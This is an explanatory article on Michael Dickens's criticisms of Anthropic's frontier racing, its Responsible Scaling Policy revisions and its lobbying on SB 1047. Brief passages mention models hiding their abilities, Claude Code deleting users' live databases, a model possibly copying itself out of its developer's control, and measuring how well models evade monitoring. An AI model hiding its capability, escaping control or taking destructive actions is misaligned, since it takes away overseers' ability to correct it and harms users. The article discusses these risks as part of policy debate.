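# Michael Dickens's criticisms of Anthropic's strategy and trustworthiness

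## Who is Michael Dickens, and what has he said about Anthropic?

Michael Dickens is a researcher and donor in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. He posts long essays about where to give money on his own website and the movement's EA Forum, and shorter pieces on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long history of debate about the dangers of advanced AI. Since 2024 he has criticised Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for speeding up a dangerous race and not being fully honest about it. Anthropic's founders started the company because they feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Dickens shares that fear but thinks they have made this outcome more likely.

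### Anthropic and the terms of the argument

A group of researchers left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2021 after a dispute with its executives and founded Anthropic, saying that they would put safety first. The founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela. Anthropic has personal and financial ties to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work linked to the movement. While at OpenAI, Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, has invested in Anthropic. Staff also move between the two organizations. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith described giving up a research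 post of almost seven years in late 2025 to help design Claude's character.

Anthropic trains frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of ability that any developer has reached. It does both capabilities work, which makes AI systems more able, and alignment work, which aims to make them reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Dickens's criticism starts with the capabilities work, because a developer that raises its models' abilities gives its rivals a reason to move faster and with less care. This pressure is called race dynamics. Dickens favours a pause, meaning a halt or marked slowdown in frontier development, usually by law or international agreement. He wants it to reduce existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

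Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more capable. In 2024 Dickens drafted a long critique of policies of this kind, but dropped it after going back to what their advocates had written. He found that the strongest advocates also thought a full pause would be better, and supported the policies because they thought a pause was infeasible. The remaining disagreement was about how large the downsides of a pause would be.

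### How he came to AI, and what he believes

Dickens worried about AI for more than a decade but gave his money to other causes. In a 2015 essay, *My Cause Selection*, he ranked the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, second among places to donate. But he never gave directly to reducing existential risk, which he later attributed to emotion. Present animal suffering was so vast that donating to anything else felt irresponsible to him, and he distrusted people who talked about human extinction as if no other creature counted.

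Dickens changed course in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, published that November. He now ranked AI well above engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as a threat to humanity's survival. He doubted that researchers would solve alignment before superintelligent AI (AI far more able than any human) arrived. Experts disagreed about whether present methods would be enough or the field needed new foundations, and he was 70 per cent confident that it did. He was 80 per cent confident that policy work was more promising than alignment research.

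Dickens backed the choice with a rough calculation. He treated a donation to alignment research like a vote, which matters only if it tips the balance. If solving alignment costs a fixed sum, a donation makes the difference only if everyone else's spending would have stopped just short of that sum. His median guesses were $100 billion for the cost and $1 billion for the spending, but he was very unsure of both. Because both estimates have fat tails (a fair chance of values far from the middle), their ranges overlap, and the chance of tipping the balance is small but not negligible. With inputs he called made up, policy came out about three times as cost-effective as research. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs, the ratio exceeded a thousand. Research came out ahead if alignment had close to an even chance of being solved without government help. Dickens disclosed that he built the model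 after making his decision. It is useful for seeing what someone has to believe to agree with him, but it is weak evidence that he is right.

He took the more combative side of every policy question he listed. He wanted regulation soon, even if it was coarse. He wanted advocates to argue in the open instead of quietly building influence, and he thought, again with 80 per cent confidence, that it was better to work against the AI companies than with them. He reasoned that rules that prevent a catastrophe will cost the companies money, so rules the companies like will not prevent one. These positions don't require a very high estimate of the danger. He wrote that waiting for better-drafted rules would not be worth even a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of extinction, because stifling regulation is nowhere near a hundredth as bad as extinction.

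In September 2025 Dickens published a report on AI safety policy and advocacy for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. In a follow-up essay that November, *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he wrote that he had reviewed a list of possible interventions and picked four favourites: two in policy and advocacy on existential risk, and two meant to make AI go better for animals. He had at first resisted including animals because he thought an aligned AI would probably treat them well. He changed his mind because, even if there is an 80 per cent chance that AI aligned with humans is good for animals, a 20 per cent chance of a bad outcome remains, and work on that problem gets far less than 20 per cent as much money as AI safety does.

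In the November essay, Dickens also says most plainly what he wants, which is "a global ban on developing superintelligent AI until it is proven safe". He prefers a ban to softer rules because he thinks nobody knows how to write safety rules that would prevent extinction, but he also supports several softer measures, including whistleblower protections and limits on chip exports. He does not expect the ban to happen. Under the heading "There is no good plan", he wrote that he expected a pause, moderate regulation and alignment research all to fail, and that pause advocacy was the least bad option. He wrote that this ranking "just seems true to me" and admitted that he had no strong argument for it.

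In the spring of 2025, Dickens put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 2 in 3 if the AI companies follow their current plans for aligning superintelligence. He called this a weakly held belief and said his unconditional estimate was lower. By November he put the unconditional figure at around 50 per cent. The two estimates are compatible, since companies may change their plans or governments may stop them, but he did not show how he derived either.

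Dickens was more explicit about a much smaller number in a 2025 quick take (a short informal post) on whether the next generation of language models would be safe. He listed four ways that confidence in their safety could be wrong: abilities might jump off the predicted curve, current models might be hiding their skill, taking over the world might require less ability than people think, or everyone might have missed something else. He argued that nobody could be more than 99.9 per cent confident in ruling out each one, and concluded that nobody could put the risk of a path to extinction below 0.4 per cent. That conclusion does not quite follow, because an unexpected jump in ability would be alarming but would not by itself cause extinction, so the four 0.1 per cent chances cannot simply be added up to give a minimum risk.

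Dickens uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to illustrate how a catastrophe might happen. Some programmers have reported that it deleted their live databases. Dickens wrote that if someone shows Claude the command and asks whether running it is a good idea, it will practically always say no. He also doubts that Claude wanted to delete anything. He thinks language models have no real goals and take whatever action their training has made likely, so a superintelligent one might take a step it knows to be fatal without wanting people dead.

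His donations match these beliefs. Dickens has given $15,701 since 2024 on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects. About two thirds went to PauseAI groups, which campaign for a pause, and most of the rest went to a project testing which messages about AI risk persuade people. In a comment there, he advised against funding another applicant, arguing that trying to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most mental work) raises the risk of extinction. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, he announced a further $40,000 for PauseAI US.

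### His statements on Anthropic, in order of date

| Date | Occasion | What he wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, before the November election | Quick take on whether to trust Open Philanthropy | Anthropic is accelerating AGI and has "a track record of (plausibly-deniable) dishonesty"; its leaders' friendships with the funder's leaders are troubling |
| 18 November 2024 | *Where I Am Donating in 2024* | The claim that safety research requires building the most advanced models is "disingenuous (or at least motivated)" |
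| Spring 2025 | Quick take on whether AI safety people really care about AI safety | Anthropic went back on an implied promise not to push the frontier, weakened SB 1047 (a California AI safety bill of 2024, which the governor vetoed) and lied about its ties to effective altruism |
| November 2025 | *Where I Am Donating in 2025* | Does not name Anthropic; a large minority of people in AI safety are "predictably making things worse" |
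| 2026 | Two quick takes on Claude models | Asks how anyone can be sure that Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, has not copied itself out of Anthropic's control; complains that Opus 4.7 gives worse feedback on his drafts than Opus 4.6 |

Dickens has written little about Anthropic, most of it informally. His 2024 essay is the most carefully considered piece, but it includes only a few sentences on Anthropic in a long discussion of where to donate. His most serious charges come from a quick take in spring 2025, which has about forty words on Anthropic and far more on Epoch, a research group that studies AI trends. He later removed one statement from that post as inaccurate and added that he could not find the Twitter posts behind another of his complaints, about people who greet new AI abilities as "exciting". Other people have written much longer indictments of Anthropic on the same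 forums, and their evidence should not be credited to him.

In the discussion that followed, Dickens made the accusation more precise. Someone who fails to reduce existential risk might be insincere about caring. They might care about it but also about money or career, act on those other motives, and then convince themselves that the result is good for safety. Or they might have pure motives and make mistakes. Dickens counted the first two groups as "not really caring". He granted that an observer can hardly tell these people apart, and that a person may not know whether they are rationalising or honestly mistaken. His charge that Anthropic does not really care about safety could therefore be true even if nobody there set out to deceive, but his charge that it lied requires that someone did.

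Dickens gives Anthropic more credit than the table suggests. In a quick take asking whether Claude is "more aligned" than Meta's Llama, he wrote that Anthropic seemed to care the most about AI risk of all the AI companies, and Meta the least. He wanted to know whether the extra research showed up in how the models behave, but was not sure how anyone would test it. In the 2024 essay, he accepted that Anthropic's founders worry about existential risk, and thought Anthropic was the only big developer that looked easier than OpenAI to change from within. But he argued that people with the right concerns already run Anthropic, and that this has not made it safe.

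Dickens has said that he has no expertise in AI and that he reviews AI policy groups himself only because he trusts nobody else enough to do it for him. He thought there was roughly a one in four chance that posting his quick take on Open Philanthropy would do any good, and he then stayed off LessWrong for three days because he was anxious that people would be angry. In 2025, after listing his reasons for distrusting others, he told readers that "you might not be able to trust me either". He values future people as much as those alive now, so he would accept some loss to people alive now in order to delay AI. He would also, in principle, trade human welfare against animal welfare. Readers who do not share these values have grounds to discount his advice.

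In another quick take, he wrote that the campaigners he feels closest to, who he thinks are best at resisting the pull of capabilities work, have a "hair trigger" for unethical behaviour. They go after people, sometimes each other, over things that seem minor to him. He guessed that anyone inclined to speak up forcefully for what they believe will sometimes be wrong, and will be just as forceful when they are.

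## Does building frontier models for the sake of safety add to the danger?

Anthropic's founders expected very powerful AI to arrive whether or not they built it, and thought that people who feared the technology should work on the most capable systems. Dickens thinks acting on this reasoning makes the danger worse. The two sides disagree about things nobody can observe, such as how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. They also disagree about how sure someone has to be before doing harm for a good purpose.

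### Anthropic's case

Anthropic set out its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), which starts from scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computation. Several of the founders had worked out these laws in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. Training a top model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so they saw much room for growth. They wrote that they might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries, but had to prepare for the one they expected.

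Anthropic next argued that safety researchers need large models, for four reasons. First, some of the worst problems, such as a model that successfully deceives people, may appear only in systems close to human level. Second, some safety techniques work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. Third, researchers have to see how a technique holds up as models grow, because they are worried about future models. Fourth, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will have to come from large models.

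Anthropic admitted that building frontier models for safety research involves a difficult trade-off. It did not want to speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but it also did not want the most careful researchers to be stuck with systems "far behind the frontier". It said it generally did not publish its capabilities research. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, releasing it only after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

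The company also did not claim to know how hard alignment is. If it is easy, what Anthropic does matters less. If it is hard but solvable, Anthropic's research might make the difference. If it is essentially unsolvable, the company's job is to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that governments and others can stop development. But Anthropic did not say what evidence would be enough, as a critic on LessWrong complained in late 2025. The critic added that testing a model or studying its internals may reveal a problem without revealing how to fix it.

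Later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) put more weight on how developers behave. He argues that many companies can now build powerful AI, so the danger depends on how carefully they train it, what safeguards they add and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He thinks a careful company at the front can set an example for its rivals and has a better chance of being heard by governments. In 2023, Anthropic had suggested that one way this could work is if alignment research also makes models more valuable, which would give other developers a commercial reason to invest in it. The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

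### Dickens's reply

Around the turn of 2025, an Anthropic safety researcher asked LessWrong readers what the company should be doing differently. One commenter answered that Anthropic should earn the right to push the frontier each time by first making substantial progress on alignment, public understanding of the risk, and regulation. Dickens replied that he took a stronger position and did not think Anthropic should push the frontier at all, "even given the tradeoff it faces".

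Dickens first argued that if Anthropic thinks arms races are bad but believes it must speed one up to do alignment research, it should be "really really sure" that doing so is necessary. He did not think anyone could be that sure. He put the chance that it is necessary at less than 50 per cent, without explaining how he reached that figure.

Dickens's suggestion of being "a bit behind" conflicts less with Anthropic's 2023 argument than it seems to. Anthropic's four reasons support having large models, and they count against being far behind. A team whose best model is a few months behind the leader's can still study deception in highly capable systems, only a few months later. To justify going first, Anthropic needs a further argument about money, influence or what it could do with a lead.

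Safety researchers disagree about how much access they need to the best models. In the discussion under Dickens's 2024 quick take on Open Philanthropy, one participant wrote that models were now smart enough that most safety work meant working directly with them, and that most of this work happened at the AI companies. Another thought people overrated access to the best models, because researchers could do a large share of the work by prompting models or using smaller ones, and the best freely downloadable models were then close to the best overall. Neither offered a measurement, so Dickens's figure of under 50 per cent is hard to defend or refute.

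The other commenter had assumed that a company that stopped pushing the frontier would stop making money and cease to exist. Dickens thought it could stay slightly behind, or compete by making its products nicer to use, and he suspected that a model "(say) 25% worse" would not be much less profitable. He did not say what 25 per cent worse would mean. Anthropic once held back the first Claude and survived, but it had no customers to lose at the time.

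Dickens thought Anthropic could survive without pushing the frontier, but he wrote that if he was wrong, its closing would probably be a good thing. There would be less alignment research but also less racing, and he thought the net effect would be lower risk at the current level of investment in alignment. He called this a weaker argument. It fits his 2 in 3 estimate of catastrophe under the companies' current plans, since someone who expects alignment research to fail would see little harm in having less of it. But he did not discuss where Anthropic's staff, customers and computing power would go. If most of them went to OpenAI or Google, the race might slow very little.

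Dickens also warned Anthropic's staff that they have a strong personal incentive to disagree with him. Another LessWrong critic pointed out in 2025 that employees, including those who assess how dangerous the company's models are, own shares in it. Anthropic had acknowledged that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development" when it predicted rapid progress. This potential bias is a good reason to discount insiders' confidence, but it isn't evidence that they are more likely to be wrong than right.

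### How sure is sure enough?

Dickens did not put numbers on the trade-off, and the following illustration is not his. Suppose that pushing the frontier adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and that the research it allows would remove *b* points. Suppose also that there is a 40 per cent chance that this research can only be done at the frontier. In the other 60 per cent of cases, Anthropic could have done the same research from slightly behind, so the added risk brings no benefit. The expected benefit of pushing is 0.4 × *b* points, which exceeds the 2 points of added risk only if *b* is greater than 5.

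| Assumption changed | Research must remove more than |
|---|---|
| None | 5 points |
| The research needs the frontier with probability 0.9 | 2.2 points |
| The research needs the frontier with probability 0.1 | 20 points |
| Rivals would cause three quarters of the added risk anyway | 1.25 points |
| Rivals would move exactly as fast without Anthropic | 0 points |
| Other companies would do half of the research anyway | 10 points |

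Even a 40 per cent chance that safety research needs frontier models can justify Anthropic's building them, if the research is valuable enough. Dickens sets a stricter standard than a favourable expected value, which makes sense for people who have reason to distrust their own estimates.

The research also cannot remove more risk than there is. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at above 10 per cent. To pass the 5-point test, the research has to remove more than half of the risk if the total is 10 per cent, but only a little over an eighth if the total is 40 per cent. A higher total seems to help Anthropic's case, but people who think the risk is high usually also think the problem is hard, so they expect less from the research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,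 Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic is great if the problems are difficult but its approaches can solve them, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that.

The rows about rivals matter most, and nobody knows which one is closest to the truth. In 2025 another LessWrong critic of Anthropic guessed that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic had together brought powerful AI significantly closer. The critic thought that Anthropic's current effect on the pace was small and came mostly from pressure on OpenAI, which had only two or three real competitors at the frontier and might respond by testing its models less before release. The critic worried more that Anthropic's open talk of using self-improving AI to gain a lasting advantage could draw more companies and countries into the race.

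Relying on the argument that rivals would move just as fast is also a problem, because every company can make it. If four equally fast developers each reason that the other three would carry on without them, each will count its own contribution as zero, although together they make up the whole race. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a version of this reasoning in early 2025. Under the policy, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous level of capability without adequate ones, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

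### Spending a lead on a pause

A lead at the frontier could also let Anthropic pause, put its people and computers to work on safety, and resume before anyone overtakes it. In the same 2025 discussion, a commenter estimated that going from a token safety effort to a well-run one-year pause might cut the danger from around 40 per cent to 20 per cent at a moderately competent company that takes the risk somewhat seriously. That estimate supports Anthropic's case, although the commenter thought its leaders underestimated the risk of misaligned AI by a factor of about five. Spending half of all computing power and research staff on safety for two years, at about the point when AI can do AI research by itself, would also count as a pause.

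The commenter had very low confidence in these numbers. But if such a pause reduced risk by 20 points, and being at the frontier raised the chance of one by more than 10 percentage points, that alone would outweigh the 2 points of added risk in the illustration above.

Getting the lead is difficult. The same commenter's median guess was that Anthropic would be three months behind when it mattered. The commenter therefore thought that where Anthropic put its safety researchers would probably matter more than whether it stopped at the right time, and did not find it obvious that the company was aiming for a one-year pause. Another participant doubted that Anthropic would stop for long without evidence strong enough to stop its rivals too. Tests of behaviour rarely provide such evidence. For example, a security hole in code written by a model could be deliberate or an honest mistake.

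A one-year pause may also be much too short. The critic who started the discussion thought it at least 60 per cent likely that aligning superintelligence is very hard, and thought that even a 15 per cent chance of needing a pause of 10 to 30 years made Anthropic's racing look crazy. An Anthropic employee put that chance at 5 per cent. The commenter who gave the 40 and 20 per cent figures also said about 5 per cent, but thought even 50 per cent would not change the strategy much, because a one-year pause is much easier to get than a twenty-year one. This argument works only if Anthropic's racing does little to prevent a long pause, which the commenter believed because Anthropic was a small part of the opposition to one.

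### Could Anthropic have coordinated with its rivals?

A company doesn't need a lead if its rivals agree to slow down with it. In the replies to Dickens's spring 2025 quick take, someone asked how likely it was that Anthropic could have coordinated meaningfully with OpenAI and Google if it had really tried. One participant guessed about 10 per cent and thought it worth trying. They proposed that Anthropic hire a team of top negotiators to work full-time on deals to slow the race, and feared that a company would otherwise make a half-hearted attempt and give up.

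Another participant put the chance at 1 to 2 per cent, because commercial pressure was strong, an agreement to slow down might break antitrust law, and Meta, DeepSeek and xAI would be much harder to bring in. This person was not even sure that a slowdown by only some of the leading companies would be good, but still called the negotiating team a reasonable suggestion. The gap between the two guesses matters less than it seems, because even a 1 per cent chance of a deal would justify paying negotiators if the deal would noticeably reduce the risk of extinction. Their salaries would be tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

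Events in 2026 have made the lower guess look too pessimistic, though they fall well short of a deal. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, notes that the essay proposed three steps but committed Anthropic only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators a desk, a badge and a laptop inside the company. The other two were requests to everyone else. According to Trent, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei within hours. Trent considered the essay marketing and thought slower progress at the frontier would protect the companies already there.

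Anthropic went further on 30 November. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the two companies' proposals, reports that Amodei delayed training Anthropic's newest model by at least six weeks to make sure it would meet safety standards. He also proposed a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which no developer could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of future frontier models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Amodei argued that even a 14-day wait would prevent the tightest loop, in which a model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends.

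The 14-day rule applies to every new Anthropic model that advances the frontier. The company now plans to push the frontier, whatever it once said about not doing so. The delay is still a small test of Dickens's belief that Anthropic can hold back without doing itself serious harm. Six weeks is less than an eighth of the one-year pause in the LessWrong estimate, and it is too early to know whether Anthropic will lose any customers over it.

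Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry. Anthropic's caution may have influenced its rival, but the influence may well have run in both directions. As InfoQ points out, OpenAI had already published a new safety framework on 18 November, and on 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a common measure of AI capability. Anthropic's essay also mentioned in a footnote that OpenAI had begun assessing the risks of internal training and deployment that summer.

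Pachocki's measure is pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and behave well. A lower loss means better predictions. Each company would adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss.

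He first objects that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Companies could also easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.

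Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. This is awkward for his own company, Anthropic, which has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks on which it trains a model) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. He would also track how capable a finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. So far the companies have published proposals and data but have not set a joint limit. Under Pachocki's plan each would adopt the limits separately, so the competitors might not need a formal contract.

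## Has Anthropic misled people and weakened regulation?

In his spring 2025 quick take, Dickens wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic "have been caught lying about their motivations". He made three charges against Anthropic, about the AI frontier, SB 1047 and effective altruism, but gave each only a single clause, so most of the evidence for and against them has to come from other people.

### What would prove a charge like this?

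In late November 2025 a critic posted a much longer critique of Anthropic on LessWrong, arguing that its leaders do not deserve trust. Some replies discussed what makes an accusation fair. One commenter, who disclosed having about two thirds of their wealth in OpenAI shares, objected that "untrustworthy" is too vague to test. They wanted fewer claims, each solidly proved, and said good criticism names a standard of behaviour and shows where the company fell short of it. They also argued that leaders sometimes have to change their minds, so an action that contradicts an earlier statement does not prove deceit.

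Another participant suggested judging a company's promises the way people judge a friend's. People trust a friend who changes plans, as long as the friend explains to those who heard the promise why it no longer holds, and a company can do the same.

One accusation in the November post, which Dickens's list does not include, comes close to passing the test. Anthropic had asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company and not to reveal that they had signed. In July 2024, after the agreements became known, the co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some earlier agreements were "unclear on this point". One signatory replied that their agreement had very explicitly forbidden them to mention it. McCandlish may have meant other agreements, since he wrote "some", but a second person who had seen several found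 no ambiguity in any of them. The standard here is that a company should describe its own contracts accurately, and reading the contracts would show whether Anthropic did.

One reader replied to Dickens that big companies normally lie, so their public statements deserve little trust, but that this is weak evidence about their values or what they will do. In defending Anthropic's character this way, the reader conceded much of Dickens's argument, which was about whom to trust.

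### The promise not to push the frontier

Dickens wrote that Anthropic made this promise "in a mealy-mouthed technically-not-lying sort of way". The company's critics rely on what people remember of conversations with Dario Amodei, and quote no document that contains the promise.

Moskovitz, an early investor, believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier, and said so in a post that has since disappeared. The writer Gwern Branwen talked with Amodei in late October 2022 and came away with a more detailed understanding, that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for a competitor to move before catching up. The November 2025 post, citing unnamed sources, adds that Nishad Singh had a similar understanding. Singh was an executive at FTX, a crypto exchange that also invested early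 in Anthropic.

Memories like these can be unreliable. One LessWrong user recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company meant to stay 18 or 24 months behind, but the employee later denied saying it. The November post's author had to withdraw a quotation from another employee because it was actually a third person's recollection. Branwen spoke up only after people had begun discussing Moskovitz's belief, so the accounts may not be fully independent. Still, it would be odd for several people to invent the same policy.

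Amodei came closest to a public promise on a podcast in March 2023. He said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models much bigger than other organisations', and that safety work needed models reasonably close to the best. This was an opinion about what Anthropic should do, but a listener could easily have taken it for a plan.

For a while Anthropic's releases fitted the plan, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. But in March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, announced that it beat its peers on most common benchmarks, and wrote of pushing the boundaries of AI capabilities. If Branwen remembered correctly, Anthropic had always planned to train such a model and broke the plan only by releasing it. Dickens's wording doesn't distinguish between training and releasing.

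When a LessWrong user raised the matter at a social event, some Anthropic employees said there had never been a commitment, only "our de facto strategic priorities at the time". The user later listed possible explanations. Moskovitz and Branwen may have read too much into Amodei's words, or Amodei may have explained himself badly, changed his mind, chosen vague words to reassure an investor, lied, or fooled himself. The user thought even careless wording was serious when someone was raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology.

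There is some evidence that Anthropic changed its mind. In a March 2024 forum comment, Hubinger described a new approach in which Anthropic would write commitments into its RSP and then "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP". This account was public, but it came from one employee and did not address the people who thought Anthropic had promised something else. One participant thinks it was probably good that Anthropic pushed the frontier, but still concluded that its leaders were either dishonest about whether they would do so or negligently bad at predicting their own actions.

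This charge mostly holds by the friend's standard. Anthropic left important supporters with a belief about its plans, acted against that belief, and gave them no proper explanation. It is much less certain that Amodei meant to mislead them. Dickens lists this example under the heading of lies, which is odd because he himself calls it "technically-not-lying".

### The policy that took the promise's place

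If the RSP replaced restraint at the frontier, it matters how firmly Anthropic has kept to it. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and higher levels require stronger safeguards. Dickens's three charges do not mention the RSP, and the comparison of its versions comes from the November 2025 post.

The October 2023 version committed Anthropic to plan its business and finances so that it could pause training if necessary. Later versions dropped this commitment, and their change lists did not mention the removal. The 2023 version also promised to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below. Anthropic removed that promise in October 2024. An outside reporter spotted the removal the same day, but Anthropic acknowledged it only in the next version's change list, which put the removal in the wrong place. In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus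 4, the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required preventing theft of the model by employees with access to the systems running it.

A company that writes the first policy of its kind will need to revise it, and some of the 2023 commitments may have been unwise. That excuses the changes, but it doesn't excuse leaving the removal of the commitment to plan for a pause out of the change lists.

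In February 2026 Anthropic completely dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a statement published on 18 November 2026 cited that decision when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement, coordinated by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Within a week it had more than 1,000 signatures, including both safety researchers and people who want AI to go faster. Because the signatories were so mixed, the list reveals little about which complaint led each of them to sign. Twelve days after the statement appeared, Amodei announced the six-week delay and the 14-day waiting rule, so Anthropic does still hold back at times, but on terms that it sets and can withdraw.

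### SB 1047

Dickens's second charge is that Anthropic was "trying (and succeeding) to weaken SB-1047". The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to adopt a safety and security protocol, much like Anthropic's RSP, and let the state sue for large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if nobody had been harmed. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance.

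On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told a committee of the California Assembly that it did not support the bill as written, but would if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes. It wanted to replace most enforcement before harm occurred with deterrence. Developers would write their own protocols and would share liability if a poor one contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. It said that applying its own policy to a first product launch had uncovered many ambiguities, and that a state agency might enforce rules that did not work.

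Senator Scott Wiener amended his bill, SB 1047, on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill. Anthropic's letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August identifies changes the company wanted but did not get.

| Anthropic's request in July | The amended bill |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, act only against a missing or unimplemented protocol, false statements about it, or imminent catastrophic risk | Allows civil penalties only for harm or imminent risk; keeps court orders to stop dangerous conduct |
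| Let the quality of the protocol count in judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Adds this |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolishes it, but moves its main powers to an existing agency |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Removes them |
| Remove references to perjury | Removes the penalty |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Sets a fixed threshold of $10 million |
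| Remove the duty of cloud providers to check who their customers are | Keeps it |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | Keeps the short deadline |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Lightens some duties for contractors and keeps most of the rest |

In the August letter, Anthropic (2024) called the new bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The November 2025 post disputes this, counting five requests met in full, three in part and one refused. That count looks too high, because Anthropic's letter lists customer checks, incident deadlines and whistleblower rules as unaddressed. But the company got most of what it wanted on the two largest items, enforcement and the new agency. The amended bill even seems to have limited enforcement more than Anthropic asked. The July proposal would have let the state act against a developer that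 ignored its own protocol even if no one was at risk, but according to Calvin's summary, the amended bill allows civil penalties only for harm or imminent risk.

Some amendments made the bill tougher. Developers now had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, rather than just send them to the state. The rules for auditors became binding, which worried Anthropic.

For someone with Dickens's concerns, the loss of early enforcement outweighs these gains. Liability after a disaster can deter a company from causing a $500 million cyberattack, but nobody can collect damages after human extinction. The November post compares the bill with laws against reckless driving, which apply before anyone gets hurt. Another LessWrong critic thought Anthropic contradicted itself by arguing both that nobody knew how to write a good protocol and that liability should depend on the protocol's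 quality. The two positions can both hold, since courts often judge whether someone took reasonable care without a detailed rulebook, but a developer would still have to guess what a court will later consider good enough.

Anthropic was not the only company asking for changes. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, quotes Wiener, the bill's author, as saying he had "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". Nobody can say how much of the bill would have survived if Anthropic had kept quiet, but Wiener named the company first, and the changes closely match those requested in its letter.

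The reader who told Dickens that companies normally lie also pointed out that Anthropic, unlike most AI companies, did support a version of SB 1047, and "that has to count for something". The August letter partly supports this, since it assessed the bill favourably but did not formally endorse it. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and that companies like itself could manage the burden, but added that it was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it. One objection, raised in the November post, is that letters of support in Sacramento state their position in the subject line, as Anthropic's July letter did and its August letter did not.

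The November post goes further than Dickens and accuses Anthropic of trying to kill the bill. It reports that the company proposed amendments touching the remit of every committee in the legislature, which would have given each committee another chance to stop the bill. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, called this "a cynical procedural move straight out of Big Tech's playbook". An Anthropic spokesperson said the company wanted to focus the bill on frontier safety. One of its employees replied on LessWrong, calling the claim that Anthropic tried to kill the bill false and the claim that it watered the bill down "complicated". The employee said the strong bill could not pass, and that Anthropic was moving it towards a weaker version that could.

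Newsom vetoed the weaker bill anyway in September 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. The concessions did not lead to a law, but this does not show that the compromise was a mistake, since the original bill might have done no better.

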